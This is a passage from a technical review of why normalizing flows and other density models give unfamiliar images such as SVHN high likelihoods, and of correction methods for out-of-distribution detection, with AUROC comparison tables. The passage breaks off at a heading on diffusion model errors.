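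Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that a flow may leave high densities outside the data's clusters when it has to turn a noise distribution with one peak into data with several clusters. They trained small flows on two clusters of points in a plane. With one-peaked noise, the average log-density was −3.25 for the data and −4.87 for a separate group of unfamiliar points. With two-peaked noise, the average for the unfamiliar points fell to −40.11.

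Two-peaked noise also lowered the likelihood of MNIST for models trained on pictures of trousers and sneakers. But when Kamoi and Kobayashi trained models on trousers alone with one-peaked noise, the models still rated MNIST too highly. The number of clusters can therefore explain only part of the problem.

### Pixels that are easy to predict

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined what the coupling layers learn. A large scale $s$ raises the likelihood, but it also pushes $z$ away from zero and into a region of low noise density, unless $x_{\text{change}} + t$ is close to zero. The likelihood is therefore highest when $-t$ accurately predicts the pixels that the layer changes.

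Suppose one layer predicts a pixel's value and multiplies the error by 50. If the pixel is 0.50 and the layer predicts 0.49, the error of 0.01 becomes 0.5. Multiplying by 50 adds $\log 50 \approx 3.9$ to the log-likelihood, and the bell curve subtracts only $0.5^2/2 \approx 0.1$. If the layer predicts 0.40, the error becomes 5 and the bell curve subtracts 12.5. Pictures with predictable pixels therefore get high likelihoods.

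In many flows, the changed and unchanged pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so a layer can predict each pixel from its neighbours. This works for almost any picture, and best in large areas of one colour. Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the predictions of a flow trained on FashionMNIST and found that they were also accurate for MNIST digits.

Removing the neighbours didn't stop this. In another experiment, each layer of a network trained only on clothing had to predict the top half of a picture from the bottom half, or the reverse. When the picture was a digit, the first layer predicted badly, but the next two reproduced the missing half almost perfectly. Training on clothing can't teach a network to infer one half of a digit from the other, so Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that each layer encodes information about one half in the other, where the next layer can use it.

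They then tried to block both shortcuts. One change narrowed the network inside each layer so that it couldn't copy its input, and the other made information pass through more layers before it could return to the same part of the picture. With either change, FashionMNIST got a higher average likelihood than MNIST. For a flow trained on CelebA, the changes reduced the problem, but SVHN still got a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA.

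The usual training objective does little to stop a model from rating unfamiliar images as likely. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that, for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, there is another density that is identical on every training image and as high as one likes on the unfamiliar ones. They construct it by moving some probability into tiny regions around the unfamiliar images. Both densities do equally well in training, so which one a model learns depends on its architecture and training procedure. Normalizing flows can separate the datasets, and they did so when the researchers trained them to raise the likelihood of one and lower that of the other.

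In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) give more evidence that local detail dominates the likelihoods. They trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a very broad collection of tiny pictures. All four models ranked pictures in nearly the same order, with a correlation above 0.96 for every pair of models. Glow's likelihoods also had a correlation above 0.83 with a simple score that only compares each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood.

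A Fourier transform breaks a picture into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Schirrmeister and colleagues also mixed pairs of pictures by combining the amplitudes of one with the phases of the other. The mixture mostly showed the objects in the picture that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the picture that supplied the amplitudes, and less than 0.05 with that of the other.

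In their most informative experiment, the researchers replaced Glow's usual convolutional layers, which process small patches, with layers that combine all the pixels at once. The new flow modelled FashionMNIST worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but its AUROC for detecting MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81. The images were the same in both cases, so their means and variances can't explain the difference.

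Osada and colleagues doubt that the architecture of flows is the only cause, because PixelCNN fails in the same way. This is a good objection to an explanation based on coupling layers alone, but a weaker objection to one based on local detail, since PixelCNN also uses convolutions.

Researchers have proposed that a picture's simplicity matters more directly. They tested this by smoothing CIFAR-10 pictures or adding noise to them, and measured complexity by compressed file size. In five different flows, simpler pictures landed closer to the origin of the noise space, where the density is highest. In the three flows whose Jacobian term can vary, that term was also higher for simpler pictures.

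This also explains why checking typicality in the noise space doesn't help here. As expected, CIFAR-10 pictures land about as far from the origin as typical noise. Osada and colleagues suggest that pictures of house numbers would land further out if they were more complex, but that their simplicity reduces their distance to about the same.

### Low entropy can make up for a poor match

Even a perfect model could prefer unfamiliar data, according to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. If pictures come from a distribution $Q$, their average log-likelihood under a model $P_\theta$ is

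$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q\,\|\,P_\theta] - H[Q]$$

The divergence lowers the likelihood of data whose distribution differs from the model's, and the entropy $H[Q]$ lowers the likelihood of varied data. If $Q$ has low enough entropy, its data can have a higher likelihood than the training data despite a large divergence.

For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a perfect model gives real sequences of 20 tosses an average log-likelihood of −19.4 bits, all of it due to entropy. A faulty program that always prints 20 heads has an entropy of zero and a divergence from the model of 14.7 bits, so the same model gives its output a higher average log-likelihood of −14.7 bits.

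A higher average log-likelihood doesn't guarantee that most individual pictures rank higher, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem give a condition under which they do. Suppose one picture is drawn at random from each set, and the unfamiliar picture's log-likelihood minus the familiar one's has a positive mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The unfamiliar picture then has the higher log-likelihood with a probability of at least $1 - s^2/\mu^2$. For example, if the mean is 3,300 bits and the standard deviation is 1,000 bits, the probability is at least about 91%.

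Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem didn't measure the entropy and divergence terms, because entropy is hard to estimate for pictures. Figures from Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough check. Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN pictures, so their entropy can't be higher than that. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needs 2.389 for the same pictures, so the divergence must be at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per picture. The CIFAR-10 model therefore penalises SVHN pictures heavily for being different. It needs 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 pictures, but these figures don't show how much of that comes from entropy and how much from the model's poor fit.

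The equation holds for any model and any data with densities, but it doesn't explain why the divergence isn't larger. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if the training distribution never produces images of house numbers, a perfect model would give them a density of zero and the divergence would be infinite. Real models give them a high density instead, so poor fit may be part of the cause.

### High density in a very thin region

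Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can give images of house numbers a high density and still never generate them. Probability depends on volume as well as density, so a very thin region can have a high density and almost no probability.

Their example is a mixture of two bell-shaped clouds in three dimensions, far apart from each other. The familiar cloud has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller one, $\varepsilon$, in the third, so it is shaped like a sheet. The unfamiliar cloud has $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two, like a needle. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and with 1% of the probability in the needle, the densities at the two centres are

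$$p_{\text{sheet}} = \frac{0.99}{(2\pi)^{3/2}\,\sigma^2\varepsilon} \approx 63, \qquad p_{\text{needle}} = \frac{0.01}{(2\pi)^{3/2}\,\sigma\varepsilon^2} \approx 635$$

The needle's centre has about ten times the sheet's density, but 99 out of 100 samples come from the sheet. If $\varepsilon$ is a millionth, the centre still has ten times the sheet's density when only one sample in 100,000 comes from the needle.

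The sheet and the needle differ in local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data can vary around a point. It is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the needle, because variation of a thousandth is negligible. The dimension determines how quickly the probability inside a ball grows with the ball's radius. With the original numbers, doubling the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 roughly quadruples the probability around the sheet's centre, but only doubles it around the needle's. At a radius of 0.1, the ball around the sheet's centre contains 0.5% of the total probability, and the one around the needle's contains 0.08%.

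This also explains why the effect occurs in only one direction. House numbers vary in fewer ways than CIFAR-10 pictures, so a flow can assign them high density but almost no total probability. If the unfamiliar pictures varied in more ways than the training data, assigning them high density would also give them a lot of total probability, and the flow would generate them.

### A detector that measures dimension

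Kamkari and colleagues used this explanation to build a detector that accepts a picture only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high enough. To estimate the dimension, they compute how much the picture would change if its noise vector $z$ moved slightly in different directions, then count the independent directions in which the change exceeds a cutoff. They set the cutoff using only training pictures, so that the average dimension agrees with a standard estimate based on each picture's nearest neighbours.

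The table gives the AUROC of each score alone and of the two together, using flows.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar set | Likelihood | Dimension | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |

Each score fails badly where the other succeeds, as the explanation predicts. The detector that combines them is much weaker when the unfamiliar pictures are about as complex as the training data. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.655 on CelebA and 0.562 on CIFAR-100, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Using a fixed cutoff for the dimension also lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 0.936 to 0.730.

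The combined figures are somewhat optimistic because Kamkari and colleagues took, for each false positive rate, the best true positive rate that any pair of thresholds achieved. Choosing that pair requires knowing which pictures are OOD. This method also allows one threshold to be so loose that it never flags anything, which helps explain why the combined result in each row equals the better of the two single ones. Someone who doesn't know what kind of strange input to expect has to keep both thresholds strict. If each wrongly flags 5% of ordinary pictures, the two together could wrongly flag up to 10%.

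### Which explanations are compatible?

Several of these explanations are compatible because they explain different things. A thin region can have high density yet contain almost no probability, but this doesn't explain why the density is high for house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues accept local pixel correlations as the explanation for that, at least for flows. Entropy is related to both explanations, because data that vary in fewer directions, or have more predictable pixels, usually have lower entropy.

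The dimension-based detector's success is therefore weaker evidence for thin regions than it seems, because house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 pictures in all these senses, and a detector that measured any of them might work about as well. Pictures made by varying the brightness of one fixed noise pattern would help to separate dimension from smoothness, since they vary in only one direction but have no smooth areas. If flows gave them low likelihoods, low dimension alone wouldn't be enough to cause the problem. Stronger evidence against the thin-region explanation would be unfamiliar pictures that varied in more directions than the training data and had higher likelihoods, but still never appeared among the model's samples.

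The effects of variance and local correlations are also hard to separate using the existing experiments. Greying a picture reduces its variance and makes neighbouring pixels more alike, and the Fourier amplitudes determine both properties. The architecture experiment supports local correlations as the explanation, but a more direct test would be to shuffle the pixels within each house-number image. This keeps the variance the same but makes neighbouring pixels useless for prediction. If the likelihoods stayed high, variance would be the better explanation.

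Researchers disagree about whether a perfect model would fail on these datasets. Under Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's main argument, it could, provided the training distribution could occasionally produce a house number. Kamkari and colleagues think it extremely plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap, in which case a perfect model would give house numbers zero density.

Artificial data could help show how much poor fit contributes. Researchers could train one flow on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, then use samples from the two flows in place of the real datasets. They would know the density of every sample, so they could calculate both entropies. A third flow, trained only on samples from the first, would show how much of the difference in likelihood comes from entropy and how much from poor fit. The answer might not fully apply to photographs, because flows rate real pictures and their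 own samples so differently.

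## Can a density score be corrected?

If a density model gives simple pictures high likelihoods regardless of what they show, one remedy is to estimate how much of a picture's likelihood comes from its simplicity and subtract that amount. Other remedies use the model's output differently, for example by treating an unusually high likelihood as a warning that the input may be out-of-distribution.

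### Subtracting a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train two density models and subtract one log-likelihood from the other:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

A low value marks an input as OOD. The first model learns from the ordinary training data, and the background model learns from copies with some values changed at random. These changes damage the objects but roughly preserve general statistics, such as how much of a picture is black. If both models describe the background equally well, the background's contribution cancels and only the difference in content remains.

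The main test used bacterial DNA. Biologists keep discovering new bacteria, so a classifier that assigns short DNA sequences to known bacteria will also receive sequences from unknown ones. Ren and colleagues trained their models on bacteria discovered before a cutoff year and used later discoveries as OOD inputs. The raw likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, which familiar and unfamiliar bacteria can share. The ratio separated the two groups better, though far from perfectly. It did better on images. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) quotes its AUROCs as 0.997 for detecting MNIST with models of FashionMNIST and 0.912 for detecting SVHN with models of CIFAR-10.

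The method requires choosing what share of values to change and how strongly to penalize the background model's weights. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) changed 20% of the pixels for every dataset. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.026 to 0.851, but it failed in some cases where the raw likelihood had worked. With a flow trained on MNIST, the AUROC for FashionMNIST fell from 0.979 to 0.087. Better settings might have prevented this, but they are hard to choose without examples of the unfamiliar data.

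### Comparing the model with a compressor

Serrà and colleagues replace the background model with a lossless compressor, a program such as PNG that shrinks a file without losing any information. If $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits, the score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

and a high value marks the picture as OOD. This is the universal critic's score, with the compressed size in place of the uncomputable length of the shortest description.

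The figures in this example are invented:

| Picture | Bits under the model | Bits under the compressor | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain unfamiliar image | 6,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 |
| Familiar photograph | 9,000 | 11,000 | −2,000 |

The raw likelihood ranks the plain image as more familiar because the model encodes it in fewer bits. The corrected score ranks the photograph as more familiar because the model uses 2,000 fewer bits than the compressor on the photograph but 1,500 more on the plain image.

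Serrà and colleagues tested whether simplicity raises the likelihood by averaging images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose as the blocks grew. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Compressed size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 for detecting SVHN, almost the same as the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood.

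With FLIF, an image compressor, the correction raised Glow's AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN and from 0.621 to 0.863 for CelebA. It helped less with CIFAR-100, where the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 for Glow and from 0.526 to 0.535 for PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model.

The choice of compressor can greatly affect detection. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. But JPEG2000 was the best of the three for detecting SVHN with a model trained on CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues suggest using whichever compressor gives the smallest file for each picture. This fits the theory, since a smaller file is closer to the shortest possible description, but it made no clear difference in their experiments because FLIF nearly always gave the smallest file.

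Later tests of the correction gave conflicting results. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) used PNG file size to correct the scores of a flow trained on CelebA and got an AUROC of 0.077 for SVHN, lower than the 0.179 from the raw likelihood. Kim and Yoon also used PNG, with a different kind of flow, and got 0.800 for the same pair. The lower figure is surprising because house numbers usually compress to small files, so subtracting the file size should make them look more suspicious relative to faces. A difference in implementation might be responsible.

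### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

A typicality test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, apply it to a batch of $M$ inputs and flag the whole batch if

$$\left|\,-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\,\right| > \epsilon$$

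The entropy estimate $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training data. The threshold $\epsilon$ is set using many random batches of familiar pictures that the model wasn't trained on, so that 99% of these batches stay below it.

The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test detected with Glow. The test wrongly flagged 0% to 2% of familiar batches. NotMNIST is a set of letters in many typefaces.

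| Trained on | Unfamiliar set | 2 pictures | 10 pictures | 25 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because averaging reduces random variation. Suppose the log-likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar pictures both have a standard deviation of 1,000 bits, and their averages differ by 1,000 bits. If a test of single pictures is to wrongly flag only 1% of familiar ones, its threshold must be about 2,600 bits from the average for familiar ones, and it catches only about 6% of unfamiliar ones. With batches of 25, the standard deviation of the average falls to 200 bits and the threshold to about 515, so the test catches about 99% of unfamiliar batches.

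The gain depends on every picture in a batch coming from the same source. In the same example, one strange picture whose log-likelihood is 3,300 bits too high would shift the average of a batch of 25 by only 132 bits, so the test would usually miss it. The batch test is therefore useful for detecting a failed camera, but not for deciding whether to trust a classifier's answer to one photograph.

Serrà and colleagues list the typicality test's score for SVHN as 0.420 in a table of AUROCs, which would be worse than guessing. That number matches the test's detection rate at one threshold, where it caught 42% of two-picture batches. They also applied a similar two-sided test to single pictures and got an AUROC of 0.845 for SVHN.

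The test can't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar pictures at any batch size if both have the same average likelihood. With a Glow model trained on CelebA, the average for CIFAR-10 was closer to the entropy estimate than the average for new CelebA pictures was. With PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches at every batch size in the table. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 pictures in each.

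Testing single pictures also causes false alarms when the training data are varied. Bomatter and colleagues found that the pictures a typicality test rated most suspicious were mostly CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds. CIFAR-10, the training data, contains both simpler and more complex pictures than SVHN, so the test flagged the extremes of CIFAR-10 before the house numbers in SVHN.

### Penalising disagreement between models

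Density models that start from different random weights may agree about familiar inputs and disagree about unfamiliar ones, where the training data don't determine the answer. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, use this disagreement to correct the likelihood. They train five models and compute the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

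WAIC subtracts the variance of the log-likelihood across the models from its average, and a low WAIC marks the input as OOD. For example, suppose a familiar picture has an average log-likelihood of −7,000, with a standard deviation of 10 across the models. Its WAIC is −7,100. An unfamiliar picture with an average of −5,000 and a standard deviation of 60 has a WAIC of −8,600, so the correction reverses the ranking.

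For models trained on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues quote excellent AUROCs for WAIC, 1.000 for SVHN and 0.997 for CelebA. This success puzzled Choi and colleagues, who had expected WAIC to fail. In their test with simple bell curves, WAIC was highest at the centre, just like the likelihood, and Glow maps SVHN's house numbers closer to the centre of the noise space than CIFAR-10 pictures. WAIC worked because the likelihoods of the house numbers happened to vary more between their models.

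Other researchers couldn't reproduce this result. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five Glow models, but the WAIC scores of house numbers (SVHN) overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or were higher. Neither the original study's optimiser nor its early stopping made a difference. With five newer flows, Bomatter and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.332 for SVHN, and the models disagreed about equally over both datasets. They suspect that their flows give more stable likelihoods than Glow, but this can't explain why the earlier replication with Glow also failed.

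The formula is also sensitive to units, because it subtracts the variance of the log-likelihoods, a squared quantity, from their average. Converting from natural units to bits multiplies the average by 1.44 and the variance by 2.08, which can change the ranking of two pictures. Rescaling wouldn't have made the later tests succeed, though, because the variance itself barely separated the datasets.

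### Combining several statistics

The choice of statistic determines which strange inputs a typicality test can find. For example, the point at the centre of a high-dimensional bell curve has an ordinary first coordinate, but its distance from the centre, zero, is very unusual. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) therefore combines several statistics of each input. The name of its method, DoSE, comes from physics, where the density of states is the number of states of a system that share a given value, such as the same energy.

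DoSE first computes each statistic $T_d$ for all the training inputs and fits a smooth curve $q_d$ to the resulting histogram. The score of a new input adds up how common its values are:

$$\mathrm{DoSE}(x) = \sum_d \log q_d\big(T_d(x)\big)$$

A low total marks the input as OOD. For a flow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two components, the noise density and the Jacobian term. If one component is unusually high and the other unusually low, the log-likelihood can look ordinary, but both unusual values lower the DoSE total. Unlike the original typicality test, DoSE is designed for single inputs.

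Adding the logarithms assumes the statistics are independent, which can't be true for a flow because the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two. Morningstar and colleagues also offer a version that avoids this assumption by fitting one boundary around all the statistics. They tested DoSE on Glow and VAEs and reported the best results among methods that use neither class labels nor OOD examples.

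In later tests by Bomatter and colleagues, DoSE was only slightly better than single-picture typicality. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.802 for SVHN and 0.432 for CelebA. Like typicality, it also wrongly flagged very simple CIFAR-10 pictures, because an unusual likelihood lowers the total score even when the picture is familiar.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar pictures

Data with low entropy can have a high average likelihood even if they match the model badly, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem showed. Kim and Yoon try to remove this advantage by adding noise to unfamiliar pictures before the flow scores them. If the unfamiliar pictures have entropy $H(Q)$ and $d$ pixel values each, adding independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value raises their entropy to at least

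$$\frac{d}{2}\log\left(e^{2H(Q)/d} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right)$$

Adding noise to images lowers the highest average likelihood a normalizing flow could give them. Noise also makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, and flows give higher likelihoods to images whose pixels are easy to predict this way.

In a first experiment, Kim and Yoon added noise only to the house numbers and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC quickly approached 1 once $\sigma$ exceeded about 0.01. But this experiment required knowing which pictures were unfamiliar. Their actual method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), has to guess:

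1. A network already trained on ImageNet turns every training picture into a list of features, which SPEM stores.
2. The same network computes the features of the new picture. SPEM finds the most similar stored list and records the similarity $\lambda$, where 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction.
3. SPEM adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma = (1-\lambda)\,\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is usually 0.4.
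4. The flow computes the likelihood of the noisy picture, and a low value marks it as OOD.

A picture with a similarity of 0.95 would receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.70 would receive six times as much.

The table compares AUROCs for the flow's raw likelihood, SPEM, SPEM-noise (a version that gives the flow only the noise), and the similarity $\lambda$ without any flow.

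| Trained on | Unfamiliar set | Likelihood | SPEM | SPEM-noise | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column makes it doubtful that the flow contributes anything. Across the ten pairs Kim and Yoon tested, SPEM beat the similarity score only once, by 0.0003, and they don't claim that SPEM is the better detector. In SPEM-noise, the only information the flow receives about the picture is the strength of the noise, which depends only on $\lambda$, so its likelihood is an indirect measure of $\lambda$.

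To test SPEM with a less accurate similarity score, Kim and Yoon drew random values of $\lambda$ that were only slightly higher for familiar pictures. With a flow trained on SVHN, these values alone had an AUROC of 0.759 for detecting CIFAR-10, and SPEM raised this to 0.816. But the flow's raw likelihood reaches 0.997 on the same pair, so the noise in $\lambda$ destroyed most of the information the flow provided.

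Kim and Yoon interpret SPEM-noise as evidence that a flow's likelihood depends more on a picture's entropy than on its content. The experiments show that noise reliably lowers the likelihood. They are weaker evidence that low entropy caused the original failure, because enough noise would lower any picture's likelihood, regardless of why it was high.

### Does the noise look like noise?

A white noise test checks whether a flow turns a new picture into white noise, whose values are independent. The simplest version, the annulus method, measures only the length of the noise vector, which should be about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. It works poorly with Glow. Choi and colleagues found that Glow mapped even CIFAR-10 pictures to vectors shorter than this, and in tests by Nalisnick and colleagues, the annulus method detected only 35% of batches of 25 SVHN pictures.

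Length is also a weak test in principle, because a flat image in which every value is 1 passes it. Bomatter and colleagues test more properties with a method called Signal in the Noise (SITN). They use a continuous normalizing flow, which gradually moves each point from noise to picture. To build the flow, they train a network to predict the direction $x - z$ from the mixture $(1-t)\,z + t\,x$, where $x$ is a picture, $z$ is random noise and $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Following the predicted directions backwards from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$ turns a picture into a noise vector.

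A single picture gives $D = 3072$ noise values. If the noise is genuine, these are 3,072 independent draws from the same standard bell curve, which is enough for a statistical test without a batch of pictures. SITN computes two statistics. The first, the Anderson–Darling statistic, checks whether the values have the right spread and shape:

$$A = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big]$$

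The values $z_{(1)}, \dots, z_{(D)}$ are in ascending order, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the bell curve below $z$. The statistic is large when some part of the curve contains too many or too few values. It easily detects the flat image, whose values are all equal.

This first statistic ignores where each value is in the image. If we took genuine noise and rearranged its values from smallest to largest, $A$ would stay the same, although the image would now be a smooth gradient. The second statistic catches such patterns. SITN applies a Fourier transform to the noise and divides the standard deviation of the waves' power by its average:

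$$C = \frac{\sigma_{\text{power}}}{\mu_{\text{power}}}$$

White noise has a $C$ of about 1. A pattern concentrates the power in a few waves and makes $C$ larger.

For each statistic, SITN then computes the share of familiar validation pictures with a lower value, and uses the larger of the two as the score. If a picture's $A$ is higher than that of 60% of the validation pictures and its $C$ is higher than that of 99%, its score is 0.99.

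Bomatter and colleagues compared the methods on the same three flows. They shrank large pictures to the size of the small ones, because enlarging small pictures blurs them and makes them easy to detect. The table gives AUROCs.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar set | Likelihood | Compressor | Typicality | WAIC | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.332 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
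| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.450 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.745 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.736 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.449 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN is the only correction in the table that never does much worse than the raw likelihood, and it is the best method on five of the six pairs. It also had the highest average AUROC on 19 kinds of artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, 0.85 compared with 0.78 for DoSE. It was weakest on pictures with altered contrast (0.60) and simulated fog (0.64).

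The pictures it rates most suspicious include some ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with large plain backgrounds. The flow fails to turn these backgrounds into noise, so they remain visible as patches in the noise image. Bomatter and colleagues think the network's architecture probably causes this.

That failure also suggests why the method works. Le Lan and Dinh's argument about coordinates implies that even a perfectly fitted flow could map a house number to noise that passes both tests. In practice, the flow leaves visible traces of many house numbers in the noise, such as checkerboard patterns. SITN depends on these traces, and a different architecture might leave fewer.

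Bomatter and colleagues also prove a limit on false alarms. Taking the larger of two shares produces too many alarms at a fixed threshold, because either statistic can trigger one. SITN therefore uses half of the validation pictures to compute the shares and the other half to choose the threshold. With $n$ validation pictures and a target rate of $\alpha$, the true false positive rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no higher than

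$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

The guarantee is loose for realistic sample sizes. With 5,000 validation pictures, as for CIFAR-10, and 95% certainty, the extra terms add up to about 0.15, so a target false-alarm rate of 5% guarantees only a rate below about 20%. Guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point of the target would take about a million pictures. The measured rate on CIFAR-10 test pictures was much closer to the target than the proof requires. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many unfamiliar pictures the detector will miss.

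### What each method assumes

Each correction works only if the unfamiliar data differ from the training data in a particular way.

| Method | Assumption about unfamiliar inputs | Extra model | Several inputs at once | Tuning on OOD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background ratio | Their content differs, and both models describe their background equally well | A second density model | No | Useful for choosing two settings |
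| Compressor | A general compressor describes them well compared with the model | No, only a compressor | No | Not required, but the best compressor varies |
| Typicality | Their average likelihood is too high or too low | No | Yes, for reliable results | No |
| WAIC | Separately trained models disagree about them | Four more density models | No | No |
| DoSE | At least one chosen statistic has a rare value | No, only curves fitted to the statistics | No | No |
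| SPEM | A pretrained network gives them unfamiliar features | A pretrained image network | No | Useful for choosing the noise strength |
| SITN | Their noise has the wrong shape or visible patterns | No | No | No |

For someone with a single input and no idea what might go wrong, SITN has the best evidence among the methods that use only a density model. Serrà and colleagues' compressor correction is a reasonable choice when the main worry is very simple inputs, such as blank frames from a broken camera, because it detected single-colour images perfectly. Comparing a pretrained network's features directly is simpler than SPEM and about as accurate, but it only works if the network has learned to distinguish the relevant kinds of input. Such a network is easier to get for photographs than for DNA.

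The evidence is weakest for near-OOD inputs. Neither of the 2026 studies tested a CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-100. In the older results, the compressor correction's highest AUROC on that pair was 0.757, with Glow and JPEG2000. Pictures in the two sets have similar complexity and local detail, so correcting for simplicity makes little difference.

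## Can a diffusion model recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and teaching a network to restore the originals as closely as possible. The noise ranges from barely visible to so strong that almost nothing of the picture remains. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. Researchers can therefore measure several things besides likelihood.

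### Add noise, remove it, measure the error

The simplest detector repeats the training exercise on a new picture. It adds noise, lets a model trained on familiar pictures remove it, and measures the reconstruction error:

$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma, z}\left[\,\|D(x + \sigma z) - x\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $D$ is the denoising network, $z$ is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences over all pixel values, and the average covers several noise strengths. A high score marks the picture as OOD.

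Noise destroys information, and the network has to replace it using what it learned in training. A network trained only on faces should therefore restore a noisy house number badly.

A diffusion model can sometimes recognise unfamiliar inputs. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) tested this score on standard sets of small images. For a model trained on SVHN, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA. But for a model trained on CIFAR-10, it was only 0.148 for SVHN, because the model usually restored SVHN's house numbers more accurately than new CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles. Models trained on CIFAR-10 also assign higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images.

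### Why easy pictures get low errors

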